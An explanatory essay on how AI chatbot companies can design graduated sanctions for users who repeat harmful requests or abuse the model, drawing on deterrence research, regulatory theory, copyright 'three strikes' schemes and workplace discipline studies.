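# Designing escalation ladders for AI responses to repeated abusive or harmful requests

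## What an escalation ladder is and why sanctions are graduated

An escalation ladder is a planned series of responses that grow firmer as a person repeats unwanted conduct. Each step consists of a response and the condition that triggers it. Criminal courts, regulators and sports officials have long given light penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for later offences. Companies that run AI chatbots now do the same with people who keep asking for dangerous help or abusing the model.

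Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to read an ex-partner's private messages in secret. The model refuses. The user rephrases the request as a scene for a novel, gets a second refusal, calls the model a string of names and asks again. The company that runs the chatbot has roughly these responses to choose from:

| Step | What happens to this user | Who delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to explain how to get into the phone | The model |
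| Redirection | The model declines, and offers help with the worry behind the request, such as how to handle the break-up | The model |
| Warning | A notice explains what further attempts will lead to | The model or an automatic message |
| Ending the conversation | The chat accepts no more messages | The model or an automatic filter |
| Suspension | The user loses access for a time | An automatic system or company staff |
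| Account closure | The user loses the account for good | Company staff, usually after a review |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this division of labour for violent content on ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, automatic systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. The company then disables accounts where it finds a serious violation, and it hears appeals. OpenAI has since announced steps between refusing a request and disabling an account. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. Anthropic lets its model, Claude, decide whether to end a chat. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now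 Terminate Dangerous Interactions* quotes the condition that Claude may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed.

### Harmful requests and abusive conduct

The user in the example made a harmful request and was also abusive. A harmful request, such as the question about the ex-partner's messages, is a request for help or content that could injure people, even if it is worded politely. Abusive conduct, such as the name-calling, means insults, threats or cruelty directed at the AI system itself, even if the user is asking for something harmless.

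Company rules have begun to treat abuse of a model differently from harmful requests. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added provisions on abusive behaviour toward its models, in force from 12 November, alongside its existing rules on weapons, surveillance and other misuse. Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026) that the new rule applies only in extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the rule excludes everyday frustration, criticism and legitimate testing, that it is enforced mainly by ending the conversation, and that the policy does not explicitly mention bans. By contrast, OpenAI's stance on people who use its tools to assist violence is zero tolerance and immediate loss of access.

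The difference makes sense because a harmful request can lead to the injury of a third party, which an insult to a chatbot cannot do, at least not directly. The same step may still serve for both. Anthropic, for example, introduced the ability to end conversations for "persistently harmful or abusive" exchanges. But a company should count insults and harmful requests separately. If it combines them, a foul-mouthed but harmless customer moves closer to having their account closed, and the total no longer measures danger to anyone.

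### When a penalty deters

A ladder can have several purposes, but most arguments about its shape start from deterrence, which means avoiding an act because of the penalty expected for it. The textbook condition is short. A penalty deters when its probability (p) times its severity (s) exceeds the benefit of the act (b):

p × s > b

Suppose a user values a forbidden answer at $10 and would lose $40 from a month's suspension. If the company catches and suspends one attempt in ten, the expected loss is $4, so the attempt is worth making. If it catches three in ten, the expected loss is $12 and the user stays away. A three-month suspension, with a loss of $120, would also bring the expected loss to $12 even if the company still caught only one attempt in ten.

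Refusals reduce the expected gain from each attempt. If the model refuses nineteen rephrasings in twenty, each attempt at the $10 answer is worth only 50 cents on average, so an expected loss of $4 is more than enough to deter it. If the model complies half the time, each attempt is worth $5, and the same $4 is too little. Refusals don't reduce the gain from abusive conduct in this way, since a person who enjoys insulting the model gets that enjoyment whether or not it helps.

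A company can raise the expected penalty equally by making a sanction more likely or more severe, but research on crime finds that the two don't deter equally. Nagin's review, *Deterrence*, distinguishes certainty (how likely a sanction is once someone offends), severity (how onerous it is) and immediacy (how soon it follows). It concludes that the certainty of being caught is the more effective deterrent, and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little or nothing. David Lee and Justin McCrary, for instance, found almost no sudden drop in offending in Florida crime records at eighteen, when people become subject to adult courts and their heavier penalties. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that California's threat of 25 years or more for a third serious felony lowered arrests by about 20% among people with two such convictions, but that the cost of the added imprisonment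 probably far exceeded the benefit.

A sanction still has to reach some minimum severity. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, David Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent prospect of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin takes this to mean that a consequence can work without being draconian, as long as it is unpleasant enough.

The importance of speed is less settled. Tyler (2025) ranks it second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious, noting that researchers have studied speed far less, partly because it is hard to measure, and that in theory a person might prefer to get an unpleasant sanction over with.

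Certainty and speed are easier to achieve with a chatbot than in policing, because software can check every message and respond within seconds. But according to Nagin, part of the fear of arrest is fear of what friends, family and employers will think. A private chat has no such audience, so deterrence has to depend more on the formal sanction.

### Why the first steps are mild

A mild first step looks like an error by the arithmetic above, because a bare warning imposes no penalty and so cannot outweigh any benefit to the user. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom ran into this puzzle while studying how fishers, irrigators and forest users govern shared resources. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) sets out eight design principles drawn from communities whose arrangements had lasted a long time, some for centuries. The fifth is graduated sanctions,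 which are penalties that usually start low and depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. In many of these communities, the first penalty was smaller than the gain from breaking the rule.

Ostrom explains the first sanction as a way to inform people who may have broken a rule by accident or because they were in difficulty. A token penalty shows them that somebody noticed, which makes them expect a higher chance of being caught next time, and that the others still trust them. Ignoring the breach would be worse, because people who cooperate only as long as their neighbours do would start to stop cooperating.

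The principles have decent support as a set. Michael Cox coded 33 studies that had tested them and found 24 moderately or highly supportive. That tally does not isolate graduated sanctions from the other seven principles, which include rules that users help write and monitors who answer to them. Chatbot users have neither, and they do not see one another's penalties. They can plausibly still learn from a sanction that they broke a rule and that the system detected it, which may be enough to stop someone who did not know what was allowed.

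Companies also make mistakes, including false positives, where they treat a harmless request or user as a violation. OpenAI concedes that its automatic systems can pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 users for the first time and 300 of them are harmless. A warning as the first step would annoy those 300 people, whereas closure would take away their accounts and whatever they kept there. Waiting for a second flag helps separate the harmless users from the rest, but only to a degree, because errors repeat. A crime novelist who triggers the filter on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday.

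Starting with a mild sanction also leaves a company with stronger ones to threaten. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) built a theory of business regulation around this point in *Responsive Regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion, where most cases should end, and rises through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and temporary loss of a licence to permanent loss of it. An agency that can only revoke licences permanently is weak, because that sanction is so drastic that the agency can almost never use it. Broadcasters know that a regulator will not take a television station off the air over a minor breach, so in terms of the deterrence condition, severity is very high but probability is close to zero. Smaller sanctions make the agency's threats believable because it could plausibly use them for lesser breaches.

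The pyramid also deals with mixed motives. In his fieldwork with executives in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite found some who complied because they thought it right, even where nobody would have punished them, and others who looked for what they could get away with. A regulator that punishes first insults the first group, while one that only persuades is exploited by the second. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend "tit-for-tat", in which the regulator cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives as soon as the other side complies again. A ladder based on this model needs rules for reducing sanctions as well as increasing them.

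The evidence for this theory is weaker than its influence might suggest. A classification of 96 Australian agencies found a group that held very large powers and hardly ever used them, consistent with the theory, but the data were not enough to tell whether those agencies secured better compliance. The setting also differs, because a nursing home cannot move to another regulator, while a chatbot user can open a new account or try a competitor. The threat of the most severe sanction therefore deters users no more than the inconvenience of getting around it.

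Fairness is another reason to graduate sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency that gives ample warning and time to comply before each escalation gains a reputation for justice, and can then be severe with those who persist without losing everyone else's goodwill. This is a claim about procedural justice, the degree to which people judge the process behind a decision to be fair. They argue for this effect but do not measure it.

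### The economists' objection

Economists have found it hard to justify rising penalties. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, explains that in the standard model the right penalty equals the harm the act does, and a second offence does no more harm than the first. Versions of this model that cover several periods mostly imply that penalties should stay flat or fall. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, distinguish four cases according to what offenders gain. It may be best to punish repeat offenders more in one case and less in another, and the penalty should not change in the remaining two.

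Escalating penalties are justified again once a model allows for accidental offences, since a repeat offender is more likely to have acted on purpose. Miceli tries to justify escalation without assuming accidents, based on the cost of punishment. Some people will offend whatever the penalty, so harsh penalties for first offences mean spending a lot to punish people who won't be deterred. It may be cheaper to leave first offences unpunished and punish repeat offences harshly.

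A simplified version of the model shows how far that argument holds. It has 100 users, who each have one chance to offend per month for two months. Nothing will deter 20 of them. Each offence does 1 unit of harm, and imposing a sanction just heavy enough to deter the other 80 does 3 units of harm.

- Never punishing costs 200 units, all of it harm.
- Ignoring first offences and punishing second ones costs 180: 100 offences in the first month, then 20 offences at 4 units each.
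- Punishing first offences at double weight, and repeats not at all, costs 160. The doubling is necessary because the sanction has to cancel the gain from two offences.

If the sanction costs 5 units instead of 3, the totals become 200, 220 and 240. With either figure, the total for escalation is exactly halfway between the other two, so it is never the lowest. Miceli finds conditions that favour escalation, but only after ruling out the option of never punishing. Saving on punishment is therefore a weak reason to start mildly. The strong reason is that users can misjudge the rule and companies can misjudge the user, but the model includes neither kind of error.

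The example also illustrates the usual objection to ladders. When the first offence carries no penalty, all 100 users commit one. Someone who knows that the first two violations bring only warnings can, in effect, break the rules twice without penalty.

Shavell and Polinsky (1996), in *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that, besides its immediate penalty, a first offence creates a record that makes any later sanction heavier, and a forward-looking person takes this into account before offending. Müller and Schmitz, in *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted*, consider cases where first penalties have to stay low, as they do for a company with an unreliable filter. In such cases, it is typically best to set the second penalty higher than the second offence alone would warrant, because the prospect of it deters first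 offences too. Both arguments assume that users know about the later steps and expect the record to last, so they don't apply to someone who has never heard of the ladder or who can escape the record by using a new e-mail address.

A ladder also does not suit every harm. Mild first steps leave room for early offences to do damage, which is tolerable for crude jokes but not for help with a bombing. The communities Ostrom studied adjusted the penalty to the seriousness of the offence as well as its repetition, and OpenAI skips the lower steps for violence and bans users immediately.

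The other half of the objection is that each step filters out the people it can persuade or frighten, so suspension and closure fall mostly on those least affected by penalties. A company cannot rely on deterrence with them. Closing the account may still help by making the next attempt harder, much as prison keeps an offender off the street, but only until the person gets back in.

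## What warning letters and disconnection did to illegal file-sharing

Online copyright enforcement was an early large-scale trial of escalation ladders. From 2009, several countries adopted "three strikes" schemes, also known as graduated response. People who shared music and films illegally got warnings first, and those who carried on risked a fine, a slower connection or the loss of internet access. France sent two million first warnings in less than three years. The schemes resembled chatbot enforcement in that software detected the violations, the early steps were only messages, and users could often get what they wanted elsewhere.

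### How the schemes worked

The schemes mainly targeted peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Anyone who joins such a network can see the other users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. A monitoring firm hired by record labels or film studios would join, note which addresses were sharing a copyrighted file, and report them. The internet provider then looked up which customer had been using each address at the time. The schemes largely missed streaming sites and direct downloads, which do not show users one another's addresses.

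Giblin (2013), in *Evaluating Graduated Response*, sets out what happened next in seven jurisdictions. Three of them show the range:

| | France | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notices | Autumn 2010 | From September 2011 | From February 2013 |
| Run by | A state agency, Hadopi | Internet providers, under a statute | Internet providers, film studios and record labels, under a private agreement (the Copyright Alert System) |
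| Early steps | An email, then an email and a registered letter | A "detection" notice, then a "warning" notice | Usually two educational alerts, then two that the customer had to acknowledge |
| Last step | After a third allegation, possible referral to a prosecutor | After a third notice, a possible claim before a tribunal | From the fifth or sixth alert, a measure such as a slower connection |
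| Heaviest penalty | A €1,500 fine and a year without internet access | NZ$15,000 | The provider's choice, including a temporary restriction of access |
| When the record lapsed | Six months after a first warning, a year after a second | Nine months after a first or second notice | After twelve months without a new allegation |

New Zealand gave households 28 days after a notice to stop before it counted further infringements, and the American system gave them seven. New Zealand customers could challenge any notice within 14 days, while American customers had to wait until a penalty was imminent and then pay $35 for a review.

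All three countries were wary of the last step. The first version of the French law let the agency cut people off, but the Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do so. New Zealand passed a law in 2008 that required providers to disconnect repeat infringers, withdrew it after protests, and replaced it in 2011 with one that kept disconnection in reserve. In the United States, a provider could waive the first penalty, and the ladder stopped after the second. The companies behind the American system closed it in January 2017.

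The last step was also rare in practice. A French culture minister had predicted 1,000 disconnections a day. By September 2013, four cases had gone to trial:

- One man had to pay €150, although his then wife had admitted using the connection to download songs.
- A court found a second man guilty of failing to secure his connection, but imposed no penalty.
- A third was acquitted because his notice had gone out too late.
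- A fourth, who did not appear in court, got a €600 fine and a 15-day suspension.

That suspension never took effect, because in July 2013 the government abolished suspension for people who had merely failed to secure their connection, the only offence prosecutors had charged. The chance of losing a connection was therefore close to zero. The first case also shows that the strike goes to the account holder no matter who was at the keyboard, a weakness that shared chatbot accounts have too.

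New Zealand's tribunal had decided only thirteen cases by August 2013, partly because rights holders had to pay up to NZ$25 for each notice, and the film industry refused to send any at that price. The sums the tribunal added for deterrence ranged from nothing to NZ$600.

### Where the French scheme stands now

France still sends warnings. Arcom, the media regulator, took over from Hadopi in January 2022 and kept the three stages. But on 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the scheme breached European law. The court's *Protecting copyright from piracy* gives two reasons. The rules did not make internet providers store identity data separately from other customer records. They also let Arcom link the same person to pirated works a third time without prior approval from a court or an independent body, even though what someone repeatedly downloads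 can reveal sensitive parts of their private life.

Until the government issues new rules, Arcom may make that link only to send the first two warnings, so the ladder lacks its last step. The prime minister had still not acted on the ruling by September, according to *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice* (Rees, 2026). *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice* (Musset, 2026) reports that four associations have asked the court to force the government to act.

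The ruling concerns a public authority, so it does not directly bind a chatbot company. The worry behind it still applies, because a record of someone's flagged conversations will usually reveal more about them than a list of films.

### Why falling counts prove little

By the end of July 2013, Hadopi had sent 2,004,847 first notices and 201,288 second notices, and had reached the third stage in 710 cases. Supporters of the law took the steep fall from each stage to the next as proof that warnings worked. The recording industry pointed out that as many as 95% of first notices did not lead to a second.

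But the counts would fall even if every recipient ignored the warning, because the agency caught only some infringers and had to catch the same person again within six months to send a second notice. Suppose that someone who changes nothing has a 10% chance of getting a second notice. Two million first notices would then lead to about 200,000 second ones with no deterrence at all, which is almost exactly what happened. If the chance is higher, the same count implies a large effect:

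| Chance that an unchanged infringer gets a second notice | Second notices expected without deterrence | Second notices sent | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,485 | 201,288 | None |
| 20% | 400,969 | 201,288 | About half |
| 40% | 801,939 | 201,288 | About three quarters |

Whether the notice counts show that warnings worked therefore depends on the chance of being caught again, which Hadopi did not publish. Giblin assumed 12%, based on the share of rights holders' allegations that the agency seemed to have acted on, and allowed for the five months or so before second notices began. By February 2013 the agency had sent 1,599,847 first notices. If warnings had changed nothing, about 12% of these, or 191,982, would have led to second notices by July. The agency had sent slightly more than that, so on these assumptions people may even have infringed more after a warning.

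The calculation's weak point is that the 12% applies to allegations, not people. A regular file-sharer generates many allegations, and two of the men who went to trial had each been the subject of 100 or more. If each allegation had an independent 12% chance of producing a notice, someone with 20 allegations in six months would have a 92% chance of getting at least one. The number of second notices would then be far lower than unchanged behaviour would produce, and the law would look like a success. If the chance per allegation were 1%, the same person would have an 18% chance of getting a notice. Giblin acknowledges that better data could change the result considerably. The calculation shows only that the counts are compatible with no deterrence.

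The drop at the third stage is much steeper. At a 10% chance of being caught again, about 20,000 people should have reached it, but only 710 did. The most likely explanation here is a lack of staff. Sending an email takes little work, but a third-stage case needed an investigation, and Hadopi never handled more than 64 a month. At that rate, 20,000 cases would have taken 26 years.

A chatbot company that counts how many users reach each step will see the same drop from one step to the next, and could easily mistake it for success. Unlike Hadopi, the company can record every flagged message on its own service, so it can work out how often users repeat a violation when nobody warns them.

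### What the seven-jurisdiction review found

In France, New Zealand, the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Ireland, Giblin looked for better evidence than the number of notices sent. The seventh jurisdiction, the United Kingdom, had passed a law, but no notices had gone out yet.

South Korea's scheme is the closest match to a chatbot ladder, because it suspended accounts at services such as file hosts without cutting off people's internet access. A first suspension lasted less than a month, a second up to three months and a third up to six. Between July 2009 and the end of 2012, the scheme produced 468,446 warnings and takedown notices. Music sales grew and piracy fell over the same period, but South Korea had also brought in other anti-piracy measures, legal services had improved, and K-pop was booming. Giblin found no attempt to separate the scheme's effect from the effects of these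 other changes. Ireland's scheme mainly illustrates the risk of false positives, because technical errors led the provider Eircom to send notices to 391 customers who had done nothing wrong.

Hadopi cited four studies, which estimated that peer-to-peer use or illegal sharing in France fell by between 17% and 66%. All four came from organisations close to the rights holders, and none had a published method that outsiders could check.

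In the most transparent study, University of Waikato researchers measured traffic at one New Zealand internet provider. Peer-to-peer traffic and the number of people using it both fell by at least half after the law came into force. A year later the traffic had recovered somewhat but was still well below its old level. Encrypted traffic had risen sharply by then, and the researchers thought this was probably because people were fetching files through servers abroad, where the scheme couldn't detect them. The researchers had no other provider or country for comparison, and the number of legal music services in New Zealand had doubled at around the same time.

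Giblin concludes that there is no proof that these schemes reduce infringement, and that they are therefore "not effective". The first claim was fair on the evidence available in 2013, but the second goes too far. A study without a comparison group cannot show whether a scheme worked or failed, and the fall in New Zealand was large.

### French music sales

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) used five other countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium) as a comparison group for France. It used weekly iTunes sales from the four largest record labels, from July 2008 to May 2011. If French sales followed the same trend as the others before the law and then rose relative to them, the difference would be an estimate of the law's effect.

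Until March 2009, the French sales trend was statistically indistinguishable from the average of the other five countries. It rose above that average just as parliament took up the bill and French web searches for "Hadopi" surged, and it stayed higher for the next two years. The estimated gain was 22–25% for both songs and albums, or about 90,000 extra songs a week. If independent labels gained as much as the big four, the extra sales were worth about €13.8 million a year, compared with a reported €12 million to run the agency.

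As a check, the researchers compared types of music, since a law that reduces piracy should help the most pirated genres most. The estimated gain was 30% for rap and hip hop, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for a group of rarely pirated genres that included classical and jazz. The gains follow the expected order, but the estimates are so imprecise that the differences between them could be due to chance.

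The French newspaper *Le Monde* proposed another explanation, that the French were buying more from iTunes because they were buying more iPhones. When it repeated the exercise with searches for "iPhone" in place of "Hadopi", it got a closer match to sales. Giblin found this explanation at least as plausible, and added that the French recorded-music market as a whole shrank in 2010, 2011 and 2012. The published version of the sales study has a good reply to the iPhone theory. Ownership of Apple devices grew about as much in France as in the comparison countries on average, and iTunes sales did not pull ahead in Spain, where ownership grew most. Only about 20% of French music sales were digital in 2011, so iTunes sales could easily have risen while the overall market shrank.

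The study's timing limits its use for designing a ladder. Sales rose in spring 2009, but the first warning went out in autumn 2010, and by the end of the data nobody had received a third notice or a penalty. Danaher and colleagues therefore measured how people responded to news of a ladder. In the later data, that response is mixed with the effect of the agency's campaign to promote legal services. The labels supplied the data, and the industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the results, though the researchers describe the work itself as independent.

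### What French users reported

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) builds a model around the usual objection to ladders, that the first offence goes unpunished. If it does, the chance of detection should not affect whether people start pirating, although it may make them download less to delay the warning. After a warning, the ordinary deterrence condition applies. Oddly, the model implies that better legal services could increase piracy before the first warning, because people would lose less by having to give up piracy later.

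The team surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012 to test part of this. About 22% used peer-to-peer networks illegally, and 30% used other illegal sources such as direct downloads. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36%. If the law deterred people, those who thought detection likely should have been less inclined to share files.

In a simple comparison, people who rated the chance of detection ten percentage points higher were only about one point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. But experience also shapes belief, since people who have shared files for years without getting caught will think detection unlikely. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that about 12% of respondents wrongly believed Hadopi monitored the swapping of files on USB sticks and hard drives. That belief raised their estimate of the chance of detection but, the researchers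 argue, did not otherwise affect whether they used peer-to-peer networks. With this correction, the effect of perceived detection was no longer statistically significant.

The paper's conclusion that the law did not deter piracy is stronger than its figures support. The corrected estimate was about five times as large as the simple one, but it lost statistical significance because it was much less precise. It is therefore compatible with no effect and also with a substantial one. A statistical test in the paper also found no clear evidence that the simple comparison was biased.

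### Why the studies disagree

The two French studies can both be right, because they compared different things. Danaher's team compared France with its neighbours, so their estimate includes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country, including months of news coverage about piracy. Arnold's team compared French people by how likely they thought detection was. If the publicity persuaded worried and unworried users alike to buy more music, national sales would rise but the survey would not detect the effect. Arnold and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute the extra sales to public education rather than fear of punishment. The agency's own campaign started too late to explain the initial rise, but the parliamentary debate began early enough.

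Neither Danaher's study nor Arnold's could isolate how a warning affected the person who received it. Danaher's sales gain came before the warnings, and only 3.6% of Arnold's respondents had ever received one. Giblin had the counts but could not know what the recipients would have done without a warning. The reoffence rate after a first warning, which is the figure a ladder designer would most want, is therefore unknown for the largest scheme.

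There is better evidence that some people moved to sources the schemes did not monitor, much as banned users may return through another account. In the French survey, signs of this appeared only among respondents with many file-sharing friends, who presumably knew the alternatives. Most people did not know which sources were unmonitored, and 68% wrongly thought that Hadopi monitored direct downloads. An official French review in 2013 also found that any peer-to-peer traffic the law had removed had gone to other illegal sources, not legal ones.

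Recent French figures fit this pattern. Arcom (2025) calls the warnings a uniquely educational tool, despite their cost, and cites an 80% fall in peer-to-peer use. *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %* (Legouge, 2026) reports that visits to pirate websites, which Arcom has blocked, have dropped by 70%, but that illegal television streaming is growing. According to Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026), a quarter of French internet users still watch or listen to something illegally, and that share has stayed fairly stable. Technology and habits changed a great deal over these years, so the warnings alone cannot explain the fall in peer-to-peer use or the piracy that remains.

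A chatbot company should expect something similar. If harmful requests fall after a warning, users may have given up, or they may have taken the same requests to a model with weaker rules. The distinction matters less for abusive conduct, since a company that wants to protect its own model has done so in both cases.

### Cox Communications and the unused last step

American copyright law gave internet providers a reason to have an escalation ladder even without a national scheme. A provider can qualify for a "safe harbour" that limits what it owes for its customers' piracy if it adopts and reasonably carries out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

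Cox Communications, a large internet provider, built a ladder with thirteen steps, which a federal appeals court described in *BMG v. Cox* (2018). The first complaint about a customer had no consequence, and the next six led to warning emails. Further complaints led to restrictions and suspensions, which the customer could end by clicking an acknowledgement or talking to a technician. Cox did not consider closing the account until the thirteenth complaint, and even then closure was not automatic.

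Sony and other music companies sued Cox, relying on more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox had knowingly kept repeat infringers to protect its subscription income while it cut off customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury agreed and awarded $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The comparison with unpaid bills was damaging because it suggested that Cox could readily close accounts when it wanted to. The ladder also left a record of how often the company had learned about a customer's infringements and let the customer stay.

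An appeals court threw out one of the two grounds for holding Cox liable and ordered a new calculation of damages. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the other. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), a provider is not liable just because it knows that customers infringe. It must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which means that it either actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and internet access has substantial lawful uses, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had narrowed liability too far.

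The ruling removes much of the legal pressure on internet providers to disconnect subscribers, the last step on their ladder. It does not abolish the safe harbour, and Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* expects most providers to keep following its rules for extra protection. Another law firm's analysis, McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox*, suggests the reasoning may extend to other general-purpose services, such as online marketplaces. It also expects courts to give less weight to the argument that a platform must enforce its own terms just because it knows of a violation.

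An AI company would be unwise to read this as permission never to use the last step of its own ladder. The case was about copyright, and Cox only carried its customers' traffic, whereas a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon has written the harmful material itself.

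## What progressive discipline does to employees

Employers used escalation ladders, which they call progressive discipline, long before internet accounts existed. A supervisor first speaks to the employee, then issues a written warning, then issues a final warning or a suspension, and finally dismisses the employee if the behavior continues. Two cases published by the Milwaukee Police Department (2025) show the middle of the sequence. The department gave one officer an official reprimand for an inappropriate comment to a colleague because it was a first violation. It suspended another officer for three days without pay for a second such violation.

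The sequence owes much to American union contracts, which came to allow dismissal only for "just cause". When a union challenged a dismissal, a private arbitrator decided whether the employer had met that standard. The arbitrator would want to know whether the worker had understood the rule and had a chance to improve, and the employer could use a file of warnings to show both. Arbitration still shapes how employers behave. Franklin and Pagan (2006), in *Organization Culture as an Explanation for Employee Discipline Practices*, explain that sanctions are more likely to survive a challenge if supervisors handle similar cases alike. They cite research that found more consistent discipline in organisations with unions, partly because supervisors there carried a copy of the contract.

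The official purpose of progressive discipline is to improve conduct. The Nebraska Department of Administrative Services' *Leaders Guide to Discipline* gives the objective as correcting or eliminating inappropriate behaviour. The other purpose is to document that a dismissal was fair. *Employee Discipline for the New Workplace*, an opinion article from SHRM, a professional body for personnel managers, criticises the belief that treating people progressively worse will improve them, or will at least protect the employer from liability if it doesn't.

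An employer's success in defending dismissals doesn't show whether its warnings improve behavior. Suppose an employer dismisses ten people, each after three warnings, and wins all ten arbitrations. The warnings were well documented, but all thirty failed to prevent another violation. The files don't show how many other employees improved after a warning, or how many of those would have improved anyway. A chatbot company's log of warnings likewise makes an account closure easier to defend, but it isn't evidence that warnings work.

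### Dismissal without a warning

Employers don't go through every step for every offence. Theft and violence are standard examples of gross misconduct, for which an employee can be dismissed at the first offence. The University of Houston's *Discipline and Dismissal of Staff Employees* tells managers to follow the steps "when possible and practical". It allows exceptions only after a full review by the personnel department and gives employees a chance to respond and appeal, so the accusation is still checked when a manager skips warnings.

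Employers skip steps for offences such as assault because a second offence could put a colleague in hospital, whereas another late arrival only loses some working time. This reason holds whether or not immediate dismissal deters anyone, and it also applies to OpenAI's immediate bans for violence. The review matters more in these cases because no mild first step limits the damage from a false positive.

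### The formal steps in practice

Many supervisors avoid the official sequence. Franklin and Pagan report that 83% of the supervisors they interviewed in a public organisation in Puerto Rico relied on informal methods instead. Supervisors most often cite the time that documentation takes, and some have seen their decisions overturned on appeal. According to a 1978 study by the US government's audit office, federal agencies dealt with problem employees by isolating them, reassigning them, sending them on long training courses and even promoting them.

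The effect of a written warning is hard to measure because the employees who receive one already differ from other rule-breakers. They may have ignored a quiet word, or their supervisor may dislike them. Beyer and Trice (1981), in *Managerial Ideologies and the Use of Discipline*, studied 474 managers and found that their general beliefs about management helped predict whether they took a helping approach to a problem employee, while their use of discipline depended on the situation. Software can apply a step far more consistently than these managers did, which would make the step's effect easier to measure.

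### Punishment that depends on conduct

Research on punishment at work began with the behaviourist idea that people do something less often if it has unpleasant consequences. Treviño and Weaver, in *Advances in Research on Punishment in Organizations*, describe how later work paid more attention to the context and to how those involved see the punishment. This research also distinguishes contingent from non-contingent punishment, which matters for any escalation ladder. Contingent punishment depends on what the employee did, such as a reprimand for missing a deadline. Punishment is non-contingent when, for example, a manager in a bad mood reprimands whoever is nearest.

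*Relationships between leader reward and punishment behavior and subordinate attitudes* (Podsakoff, Bommer and colleagues, 2006), a meta-analysis, is the main quantitative summary. Contingent punishment, which depends on what the employee did, was associated with better attitudes and behaviour than non-contingent punishment. That is a good reason to avoid arbitrary sanctions. When a filter repeatedly warns harmless users, the warnings are non-contingent punishment from their point of view.

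Research on workplace discipline is weak evidence that punishing someone for breaking a rule makes them stop. Much of it relies on surveys in which employees describe their own supervisor. In *Use of discipline in an organization*, for instance, Arvey, Davis and Nelson asked 526 hourly refinery workers how their supervisors used discipline, and compared the answers with the workers' disciplinary history and satisfaction with their supervisor. Causation can run in either direction when such data show a correlation. Fair discipline may make workers more satisfied, but workers who already like their supervisor may also be quicker to call the discipline fair.

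In *The Disciplinary Experience and its Effects on Behaviour*, a small exploratory study of people who had gone through formal discipline, Rollinson, Handley and colleagues (1997) tentatively concluded that it led about half to accept the rule or at least obey it, while the other half were still inclined to break rules. They blame managers for relying on punishment that had little effect and for often seeming to want retribution. But the study doesn't show how many people would have started to follow the rule without formal discipline, and if that was also about half, the discipline made no difference.

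Some of the improvement may also be temporary. ASIS International's *Managing Marginal Workers* (2005) surveyed and interviewed 347 people in ten American law enforcement agencies about colleagues who did the minimum. Respondents said that some of these colleagues improved after counselling while someone was watching, then reverted. These are opinions rather than records of conduct, but they are consistent with Nagin's conclusion that deterrence depends heavily on the chance of getting caught.

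Tomlinson (2015) notes that discipline at work is widely regarded as a neglected subject. The studies above give almost no causal evidence that a warning reduces an employee's later violations, and none compares graduated sanctions with a flat penalty.

### Police officers after a complaint

Police departments offer better data because they record complaints against named officers and the outcome of each, but they are unlikely to sanction officers. Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, cites a review finding that investigators in Philadelphia upheld fewer than 2% of excessive force complaints. A newspaper investigation of 25 large American departments found 1,200 officers whose conduct had led to five or more settlement payments. Schanzenbach argues that union contracts and civil service rules, the same kind of protections that encouraged progressive discipline, make it hard for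 supervisors to discipline or remove officers.

Three studies that followed police officers after complaints found conflicting results. The most discouraging is *The Effect of Sanctions on Police Misconduct* (2014), which used records from a large department in the north-eastern United States. Among officers with at least one upheld complaint, those who received more severe sanctions were more likely to have another upheld than those who received none. The paper favors the explanation that officers saw the disciplinary system as unjust and reacted against it, but acknowledges that the data cannot establish the reason.

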